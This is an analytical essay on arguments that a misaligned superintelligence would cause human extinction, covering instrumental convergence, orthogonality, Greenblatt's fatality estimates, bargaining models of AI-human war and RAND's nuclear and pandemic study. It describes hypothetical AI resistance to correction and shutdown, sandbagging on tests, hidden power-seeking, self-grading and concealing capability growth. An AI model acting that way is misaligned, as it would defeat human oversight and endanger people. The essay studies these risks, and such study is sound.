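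Gallow then supposes, as a concession to Bostrom, that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and works out which choices they would favour. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The biases he does find may be slight, because he counts an option as convergent if the AI is more likely to choose it than if it picked at random. With ten options, a probability of 11 percent would be enough. He concludes that these results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

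Thorstad, who criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, similarly argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that agents have many goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. To show that AIs would disempower humanity, someone would have to show both that power would help them and that they care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states, which seek power but may also give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

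Defenders of Bostrom can reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply makes an assumption about the AI's desires after agreeing that we know nothing about them. That seems right, but it doesn't address the risk of failure. A person may decide against trying to get rich mainly because they would probably fail. That probability depends on ability, and the first premise is that the AI has enormous ability.

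Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities with which it can do so. If one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make such results true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also show that an agent may accept some loss or risk to gain power. They also cover survival, which Gallow had left off his list. Survival gives an agent more options because a destroyed agent can do nothing more, while a surviving one could normally get the same result by choosing to do nothing.

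But Tarsney argues that most real choices give an agent more of one kind of power and less of another, so nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, as before. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half and leaves the other three at a sixth each. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for two agents that use each power as well as they can.

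| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes are good) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good) | 33% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please should choose the power to rule something out, and the other agent should choose the opposite. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem, so in many cases instrumental convergence predicts nothing.

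The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to being able to do whatever it wants. Tarsney argues that almost any agent would want near-absolute power unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many agents with similar abilities, none can hope for that much power, so we can infer relatively little from instrumental convergence. The argument for the second premise is therefore stronger if an intelligence explosion puts one AI far ahead of everyone else, and weaker if many systems improve at a steady pace.

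An AI could also gain power without taking it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so polite that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so the argument still needs a reason to think an AI's final goals would differ from ours.

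### Could a superintelligence think better of its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) ask why a superintelligence couldn't question its own goal, as a person brought up to care only about counting sand might one day wonder whether it was worth doing. They contend that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The idea that an AI could escape human control relies on general intelligence, which is like that of a human mind, only better. The idea that it could have any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is just skill at reaching whatever goal it has.

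They accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two can be combined. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals, including on ethical grounds, and revise them, while a purely instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous. They note that DeepMind's AlphaZero plays board games at a superhuman level but knows nothing of the world beyond the board. They still think an AI this limited could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

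The best reply is that an AI could have a wide range of abilities without questioning its aims. AlphaZero is harmless because it can do so little. An AI that could predict and plan in every field, including politics and human psychology, might be beyond our control even if it never asked whether paperclips were worth making. If it did ask, it would need a standard for answering. Müller and Cannon themselves say that people often reconsider a goal because it conflicts with another. An AI that valued only paperclips would have no conflicting goal.

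This reply is convincing for an AI with a single fixed goal, but less so for one with many conflicting goals, as people have. Such an AI might revise some of its goals, and we couldn't be sure whether the result would be better or worse for us.

The premise also requires that nobody corrects the AI's goals. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to resist correction, because its present goals would be less likely to be achieved if it later had different ones. Gallow reaches the same conclusion. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI with the wrong goals could let people change those goals and still be perfectly rational.

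### Training does not pick goals at random

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it establishes only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people mistake the possibility of hostile AI for a probability. Bostrom wrote that the thesis was about logical possibility, but added that an AI that cared only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare.

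The theorems about power-seeking count possible goals, and a count gives a probability only if each goal is equally likely. Companies train a model to follow instructions and to behave in ways they approve of, so its goals aren't chosen at random. If nine training runs in ten produced an AI for which shutdown was the best outcome whenever people asked for it, staying on would be best for only one AI in ten, even though the possible goals that favour staying on would still outnumber the others three to one. Turner and his colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and Tarsney says that nothing in his argument shows that the goals of real AIs will be anything close to random.

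Bostrom recognised other ways to predict what an AI would do. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose. If they copy it from a human brain, it might inherit human motives. Today's language models may also pick up some of our values and faults, because they learn first from an enormous amount of human writing. Tarsney cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained purely by reward.

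But training might also make power-seeking more likely than it would be by chance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how. Trainers reward useful results, and power often helps to produce them, so training can unintentionally reward the pursuit of power. If trainers penalise power-seeking when they see it, the model may learn to do it discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. The paper cites an experiment in which language models played games, and those trained to maximise their score took the most power-seeking actions.

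The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the sceptics are right. We can't estimate the likelihood of a dangerous goal by counting possible goals, because it depends on what training does to models. Researchers can study this in existing systems.

### Evidence from current models

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with an alien goal might cooperate with people while that served its goal and turn on them once it no longer did. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers could therefore mistake a model that behaved well only when it detected a test for one that always behaved well.

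Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too. A model that exploits a loophole may have acquired a lasting aim of scoring well, or it may just be careless about how it completes its current task. The same doubt applies to the experiment with games. Researchers had trained those models to maximise their score, so the models may have sought power only to complete the task they were given.

Omohundro described how a lasting goal of scoring well could go wrong in a more capable system. If a chess robot's goal is to raise the number in the register that counts its wins, it doesn't need to play chess, because it can change the number directly. An AI able to take over its own grading could similarly give itself high scores, and it would have a reason to stop people from preventing this.

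However, an AI that recklessly pursues a task it was given can be dangerous enough. The paperclip maker might have got its goal from a factory owner who wanted more paperclips, and it fits the scenario because it would keep going after people tried to stop it. A model that causes damage but then lets people stop and retrain it doesn't satisfy the second premise. The most informative tests are therefore those in which researchers interrupt a model mid-task, or tell it that its developers are about to change its goals, and record what it does. Even then, a model that recognised the test might behave better than it would in real use.

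## Would killing everyone serve the AI's goals?

Suppose a superintelligent AI has goals that conflict with ours and can stop anyone from correcting them. The scenario's third premise is that killing everyone would serve those goals better than the AI's other options.

### Losing power, mass death and extinction

People often use "AI takeover" to cover three different outcomes: people lose power, many people die, or everyone dies. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make finer distinctions. Loss of control means that AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Loss of autonomy means that AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Near-extinction means that the population shrinks drastically for thousands of years. They count all of these outcomes except mere loss of control as "existential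 risk".

An AI that took power from humans would not necessarily kill them. Human conquerors have sometimes massacred the people they defeated, but have often taxed them instead. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because conquerors who collect taxes need living taxpayers, while an AI might have no need for humans.

### The reasons for killing everyone

One reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that people might threaten the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that people alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence. But having built one, they could build another that might be a serious rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch all of them well enough to prevent this.

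People also use resources that the AI could use, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists air, sunlight, water and food among them. A common objection is that the rest of the universe has far more resources than Earth. Soares replies that an indifferent AI would collect anything that yields more energy than collecting it uses, on Earth as well as elsewhere.

Finally, people might die as a side effect of the AI's projects. The institute argues that if an AI's machines built more machines at an exponential rate, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

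Some of these motives lead to extinction more easily than others. An AI that feared a rival would have reason to hunt down survivors, since a small group might one day rebuild. An AI that only wanted resources would kill everyone only if its projects transformed the whole planet. The fear of a rival also weakens as the AI gets stronger. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied at length to Soares's post, thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could all but eliminate the risk from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter argued that assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person would take less than that. A fairly weak AI therefore has the most to fear from people, but it is also the least able to kill them all.

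### Could the AI manage without people?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, repair the machines, work the mines and operate the factories that make chips. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could do all of this with their own robots, and so could maintain themselves and keep expanding even if every human died. RAND's study treats the ability to operate without people as a condition for AI to cause extinction.

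Until then, almost any long-term goal gives an AI a strong reason to keep people alive. It would probably need many of them, because a chip factory depends on suppliers in many countries, whose workers depend on farmers and doctors. But this reason lasts only while the AI depends on people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI could plausibly do without people within five to ten years. According to a summary of her interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, she expects AI that beats the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thinks such systems could close the remaining gaps within another year or two, at first by using human labour to build their robots. An AI that could plan ahead might therefore cooperate until it no longer needed people.

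People might still be worth keeping as trading partners. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. Suppose one of the AI's machines can make 100 circuit boards or inspect 100 cables in an hour, while a person can make 1 board or inspect 10 cables. If the machine inspected 10 cables, it would make 10 fewer boards, so the AI gains if a person inspects them in exchange for fewer than 10 boards.

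However, the AI would have reason to trade only if it gained more from trade than from theft. If the land and energy that support the person could run another machine, the AI could get 100 boards an hour by taking them. The institute compares people with horses, which lost their place in the economy to cars. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that great superiority doesn't by itself rule out trade, because trade creates new value. That is right, but horses also created value and were still replaced.

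Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. For instance, a chess program now plays worse with a human partner than alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design a variety of minds. This seems convincing for a superintelligence that can build whatever it needs. If the argument is right, people's usefulness would protect them only for a time.

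### What sparing people would cost

The AI might spare people even if they were useless to it, as long as doing so took very few resources. Christiano complained that Soares hadn't estimated how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, reached a similar figure in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He reasons that the main drawback of sparing people is delay, because an AI would have to expand its industry more slowly to keep them alive. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and thinks it is very likely less than a year. The delay would probably reduce what AIs could eventually collect from the rest of the universe by well under a billionth.

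Sparing humanity would take so small a share of the AI's resources that a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would gladly spend much more than that on minor concerns such as treating fictional characters well. He thinks a mind that came out of a messy training process might easily care a little about the civilisation that made it. Greenblatt adds that others, including aliens the AI meets later, might offer it something in exchange for sparing people. This is very speculative, but it would take only a few such offers, because the AI would be giving up so little.

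Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the AI would have to care about us in exactly the right way. People who love nature might still want to get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit us to suit its other preferences. An AI might also grant every wish anyone made until someone wished for the end of the world, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

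These examples are a stronger argument that the future would be bad than that everyone would die. In several others on their list, people survive, for instance in a small artificial world or permanently under the moral code of the 2020s. Soares conceded to Christiano that an AI might well care slightly about something rather like humans. He reasonably doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces us with an improved imitation, but an AI that cared a little about the people already alive would have no need to replace them.

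A low price doesn't guarantee that the AI would pay it. Greenblatt gives three ways in which a slight preference might fail:

- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay matters to it far more than a month's share of the distant future. (He notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, and more reason to accept a deal.)
- Several AIs are racing one another. A few days make almost no difference to their combined resources, but might decide which of them gets most.
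- The AI never gets round to it, as people and organisations often fail to act on very minor priorities.

Competition seems the most serious of these, and Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that they might stop any one system from taking over. Having many AIs could therefore make a takeover less likely but more deadly if it happened.

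### How many people would die?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25 percent chance that this would lead to the death of every human within 300 years. He expects such a takeover to kill about half of all living people. He also counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without their consent. He calls his notes "low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

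| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| An AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion depend mostly on whether the AI has a slight preference for keeping people alive. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that it has at least a small motive to do so, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The chance that the motive exists and is strong enough is therefore 0.85 times 0.8, or roughly 70 percent. He raises this somewhat because the AI might care a great deal about people, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that a high fraction of people die,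 including a 15 percent chance that everyone does.

In his estimates for the takeover itself, he assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. He expects a weaker AI to kill more people during the takeover, because it would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. But an AI might have a reason to kill fewer, such as keeping human allies.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, so he isn't predicting that half of humanity will die.

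The result depends heavily on the 85 percent. One reader who accepted the general argument put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If we use 12 percent instead of 85, the chance that a small motive exists and works falls from 68 percent to about 10. Nobody knows how to measure the chance that a superintelligence would care even a little. Greenblatt has also lowered his own figures, which in an earlier comment on Soares's post implied a one in three chance of extinction after a takeover.

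In a 2026 post on LessWrong, John Clark Levin objected to the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects a takeover to kill nearly everyone, with about 89 percent of people dying on average. He argues that people would fight back if machines were making the planet uninhabitable, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner crashes. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

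Levin is probably right that resistance would make moderate outcomes less stable. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because passengers all suffer the same impact, while people are spread across the planet. He also groups extinction with futures in which the AI keeps a tiny number of people as if in a zoo, so his figures don't give a separate probability that everyone dies.

### War as a failed bargain

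Levin assumes that people and the AI would fight, but most conflicts of interest don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. Political scientists explain the exceptions with the bargaining model of war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to AI. Goldstein considers systems with roughly human abilities and power, so his analysis best fits the period before superintelligence.

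In the model, two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, whose total value we can call 1. They can agree on a division, or they can fight a war in which the winner takes everything and both sides bear a cost. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.8 and war would cost each side 0.1. On average,

- the AI gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting;
- people get 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting.

The AI therefore prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.7. People prefer any settlement that leaves them more than 0.1, which means giving the AI less than 0.9. Both sides are better off with any division that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9. The width of this range, 0.2, is just the two costs added together, so there is always some settlement that both sides prefer as long as war is costly and they agree about the odds. (Goldstein subtracts the cost from the winner's prize instead, which changes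 the range slightly but not the reasoning.)

People and the AI may disagree about the odds. If people think the AI has only a 0.5 chance of winning, they expect 0.4 from a war and won't let the AI have more than 0.6. The AI won't accept less than 0.7, so no settlement satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely with AI, because no one has fought such a war before and benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory. Many people might also assume that an AI would always be obedient. The AI can't settle the disagreement just by announcing its strength, because a weak AI would have a reason to say the same.

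People could even knowingly choose to risk war. Suppose they can make one final offer but do not know whether the AI's chance of winning is 0.8 or 0.4. A strong AI will settle for 0.7 of what is at stake, and a weak one for 0.3. Offering 0.7 guarantees peace and leaves people with 0.3. Offering 0.3 leaves them with 0.7 if the AI is weak, but starts a war worth only 0.1 to them if it is strong. If they think there is a 60 percent chance that it is strong, the low offer is worth 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34 on average, slightly more than the 0.3 they would keep by guaranteeing peace. The best offer by this measure therefore brings a 60 percent chance of war. People who understood that losing might mean extinction should be more cautious. Still, *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when one side has private information about the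 balance of power.

A settlement can also fail when both sides know the odds perfectly, because no court can make them keep their promises. This matters most when one side is getting stronger. Suppose the AI has a 0.5 chance of winning now and will have a 0.9 chance after its next round of improvement, and that a war now would settle the matter permanently. People can expect 0.4 from fighting today. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 0.8, leaving them no more than 0.2 from then on. The AI could promise never to ask for more than half, and both sides would be better off if it kept that promise, but people could not enforce it once the AI was stronger.

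The AI could try to make up for this by giving people a larger share in the meantime. But even giving them everything until it improves would be enough only if that period accounted for more than a quarter of the total stakes. The faster the AI improves, the shorter that period is and the less it can offer. Rapid improvement therefore gives people a reason to attack early, and gives an AI that expects an attack a reason to strike first or hide how fast it is improving. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as an example of a state acting to prevent a shift in power. He adds that gradual shifts are less dangerous because the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain.

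Some of the issues that humans and an AI would most likely negotiate over would change the balance of power between them. Agreeing to an off switch would weaken the AI in every later dispute, and agreeing to let the AI improve itself would weaken humans. Goldstein thinks compromise on such issues would be unusually difficult. He suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, measuring those capabilities better, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they have more to lose from war.

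If war broke out, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies often settle on limits that both recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has similar things to protect. An AI might have no cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for their own. This makes total war more likely, but even a total war can end in surrender, and an AI that had won would again have to decide whether to spare the survivors.

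Goldstein warns that the model stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. For example, if the AI had a 0.999 probability of winning and would lose 0.001 of the stakes by fighting, it would accept no less than 0.998 of them, leaving people at most 0.002. If the stakes are everything the AI could ever own, that share is still two million times the one-billionth that Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive might take. But people could not enforce the agreement, so they would live only as long as the AI preferred to keep them alive.

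## Could nuclear or biological weapons kill everyone?

The scenario's fourth premise is that an AI that preferred a world without people could obtain the means to kill everyone. Researchers can study much of this premise without knowing anything about the AI's goals, because it depends on how many people there are, where they live and what they need to survive. The most direct study is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation.

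### What the RAND team asked

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, physical scientist Michael Vermeer describes a project he proposed, which tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. He finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI, but he and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set their scepticism aside. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

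One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, which gives the study a clear target. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend. Even a disaster with a one in ten chance of killing everyone would not refute it, because the threat would not be conclusive. So if the team failed to refute its hypothesis, that would not show that the risk is small.

The team asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and left aside whether any AI would try. This division is useful because if even a determined AI would fail, its motives don't matter to the question of extinction.

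The team also counted only the death of every human as extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. It applied this standard to three threats often called existential: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, including deliberate geoengineering. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, though not completely impossible.

### How many survivors would be enough

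A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, which is far fewer than would survive this disaster.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

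To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in two million. Most of us would read the percentages in the last four rows as "practically everyone", even though the outcomes are far apart. Each row adds only a tenth as many deaths as the one before, but the remaining survivors are increasingly the people who are hardest to reach.

Humanity's chances of recovering would depend on who survived and where, as well as how many. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors and a small town would have one. Many of them might never find each other, and some would be too old or ill to start again. Four thousand people on a remote island who already farm, fish and know their neighbours would have much better prospects than the same number spread over a continent. Vermeer's "few thousand" therefore makes most sense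 as the size of a community that can feed itself and raise children.

Real disasters hit some places much harder than others, so a few whole communities are more likely to survive than if deaths were purely random. How many would survive depends on what each weapon does, so the arithmetic can't determine it.

### RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons

The team assumed that the AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that the nine nuclear-armed countries own. Even then, the team concluded, the explosions, radioactive fallout and resulting nuclear winter would most likely not kill everyone.

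Scientific American gives three reasons to doubt that nuclear weapons could kill everyone. People are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The first two reasons are about quantities that researchers can count or estimate, and don't depend on how clever the AI is. The third is less reassuring than it sounds. The asteroid strike of 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of known species, so a considerably milder event could still kill everyone. But people can store grain, make warm clothes and switch to eating fish, which dinosaurs could not do. We therefore can't judge from the comparison whether humanity would survive a nuclear war. For that, we need to know how much the climate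 would change and what would happen to food.

### What researchers know about nuclear winter

Scientists first warned of a nuclear winter in the early 1980s. Nuclear explosions start large fires that send up soot. In the lower atmosphere, rain and snow remove soot fairly quickly. If the heat carries it into the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years, absorbing sunlight and leaving the ground darker and colder. Crops then fail in countries that took no part in the war.

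A research review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, summarises climate models in which cooling starts within weeks of a nuclear war and is deepest two to three years after it. The cooling affects both hemispheres, so it would reach even people far from the fighting.

Researchers disagree about how severe the cooling would be. Most accept that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get so high (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect that it would. Some of their models of a war between the United States and Russia, with today's smaller arsenals, produced cooling at least as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age. Scientists at the laboratories that design American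 nuclear weapons generally expect much milder effects.

Ross suspects that institutional interests explain much of this split. A country's threat to strike first is less credible if its own nuclear attack would starve its people, and the weapons laboratories benefit from policies that rely on such threats. He also acknowledges that the researchers who first studied nuclear winter wanted to warn the public about the arms race. The interests on both sides are a good reason to want independent tests of the models, but they aren't evidence of how high soot rises.

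The US Congress requested an independent review of the evidence, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee proposed four scenarios for future models to study: a single explosion and wars with 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It also thought that a country at war would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. RAND's worst case involves about six times as many warheads as the largest of these scenarios. Many older studies looked at wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which the world no longer has.

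The committee's review can't confirm or refute RAND's conclusion. The committee ran no models of its own and didn't connect the four wars it considered to particular outcomes, so it gave no estimate of deaths. The remit Congress gave it also left out radioactive fallout. The committee traced the effects of the explosions through fire, soot, climate and crops to human society, and found that uncertainty builds up at every step. The uncertainty was greatest near the start and end of this chain, in how the fires would burn and how people would respond.

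Suppose an estimate passes through five steps, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all five errors went the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 32. Some would probably cancel out, but nobody can count on that.

The committee noted that the loss of sunlight might level off once the smoke became thick enough. If so, 12,000 warheads would not cool the Earth six times as much as 2,000. This gives some support to RAND's view that even the whole stockpile would not kill everyone, but it also means that a much smaller war could do much of the damage. Other, more worrying findings were that the oceans might stay cold for decades after the smoke cleared, and that damage to the ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

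A United Nations scientific panel is preparing the UN's first study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988, and Ross expects it in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, describes the panel's work as part of an effort to update the scientific assessment of nuclear war.

### From famine to extinction

The most widely quoted estimate of the famine comes from a study in *Nature Food*. Gutierrez (2026) reports in *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial* that the study found a global nuclear war could leave more than 5 billion people without enough food. If all of them died and everyone else lived, about 3 billion people would survive.

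The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter for decades, thinks the toll could be higher. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he gave at Stanford University, explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. The changed climate and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many again, "approaching the population of the planet". That would be 3 billion people if the explosions killed 300 million, or 7 billion if they killed 700 million, which would still leave about a billion people alive.

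If Toon is right about the proportions, the fallout that the National Academies' review left out would add little to the death toll. Most people would die of hunger and social collapse, and the models predict those deaths least well.

Famine also limits itself, because as people die, the remaining food goes further. If the world could grow only a tenth of the food it needs for several years, that would keep 800 million people alive with perfect sharing. For hunger alone to leave fewer than 8,000 people, the food supply would have to fall below a millionth of what the world needs now and stay there for longer than anyone's stores lasted.

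Nobody would share food perfectly. People would hoard it, fight over it and lose the means of moving it to where others were starving. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, warns that even a "limited" nuclear war could set off failures in food, water and power systems far from the fighting. These failures could kill many people whom the food supply could have kept alive. But they would do the most harm to people who depend on distant suppliers, and less to a fishing village or farming valley that feeds itself.

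The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, convened by the medical journal, was less willing than RAND to set extinction aside. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem named two threats with a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century: nuclear war that leads to global famine, and people's malicious use of AI, including to build biological weapons.

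This is compatible with RAND's conclusion, since extinction can be unlikely and still have a "non-zero" probability. The commission had no historical record to work from and relied on the opinions of experts and forecasters, so its statement adds little evidence about how the last survivors would die. RAND's conclusion seems right as a judgement of what is probable. It isn't proof, because it depends partly on climate and famine models that disagree, and nobody has tested those models against anything like a worldwide nuclear war.

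### RAND's conclusion about pandemics

Vermeer's team was less confident about biological threats. In his article, he calls pandemics a "plausible extinction threat" but notes that human societies have survived every natural plague so far. In the more guarded report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team says it was "not able to determine" whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out" the possibility.

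"Plausible" here means that the team found no decisive reason why a pandemic could not kill everyone. That falls well short of showing that one would, so the pandemic case doesn't refute the team's hypothesis either. The team thought the general argument from human numbers and adaptability was probably enough to settle the question for nuclear weapons, but it wasn't enough for a pandemic.

The main obstacle the team identified is isolation. Faced with a disease that threatened the species, some communities would cut themselves off, and extinction would require their deaths too. If one person in a thousand never caught the disease, 8 million people would survive even if everyone else died.

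There is some evidence that isolation can work. During the Covid pandemic, several Pacific island countries kept the virus out for more than a year by closing their borders, but they still received food, fuel and medicine from abroad. In a pandemic that ended world trade, isolated communities would have to live on what they could grow, catch and repair themselves, possibly for many years. Some could probably do this, as their ancestors did, but far fewer than could close a border for a few months.

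Covid was also far less deadly than the disease in this scenario. People who saw a disease kill nearly everyone who caught it would have a much stronger reason to stay apart than most people had in 2020. But the services that made staying apart bearable, such as deliveries and electricity, would be much more likely to fail.

We should therefore give this conclusion less weight than the nuclear one, whichever answer we favor. The team could start from a known stockpile and decades of published research on its effects when it studied nuclear weapons, but it had to rely much more on judgement for a pandemic worse than any in history. The three researchers couldn't determine an answer, which mostly shows that the question is hard.

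### Four conditions for success

The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction, and concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of them were missing:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
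- It would have to carry on without people to support it.

The first condition is reasonable for the scenarios that RAND studied, though it may seem too strong because Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. Vermeer stresses that none of the RAND scenarios could happen by accident. A nuclear war could start by accident, and billions might die in it. But making sure that nobody survived would be a separate and much longer undertaking, and an AI would have to want that result enough to keep at it.

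The second condition distinguishes intelligence from power. A superintelligence might be able to plan almost anything, but its plans would have no effect until a machine or person acted on them. Most dangerous physical systems belong to organisations with their own staff, rules and guards. The organisations that hold nuclear weapons answer to nine governments, several of which regard each other as enemies. An AI that could outthink all of these organisations would still have to gain control of the systems they hold.

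A plot gets harder to conceal as more people become involved. To illustrate, suppose each person who helps, knowingly or not, has a 1 percent chance of noticing something wrong and raising the alarm. With 100 people, the chance that nobody does is about 37 percent. With 500, it is less than 1 percent. A superintelligence might be much better at keeping secrets than any human conspirator, but it would have to keep this one until it was too late for anyone to respond.

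The fourth condition is what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. RAND includes it because the first disaster would not kill everyone. Vermeer writes that the AI would have to take further action after society had begun to collapse. By then, any human industry it still relied on would be failing.

These four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an AI could satisfy them all and still fail to reach the last isolated communities. Like the scenario's four premises, they are not independent of one another. An AI able to persuade large numbers of people would probably find it easier to gain control of physical systems. Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen models capable of scheming and deception.

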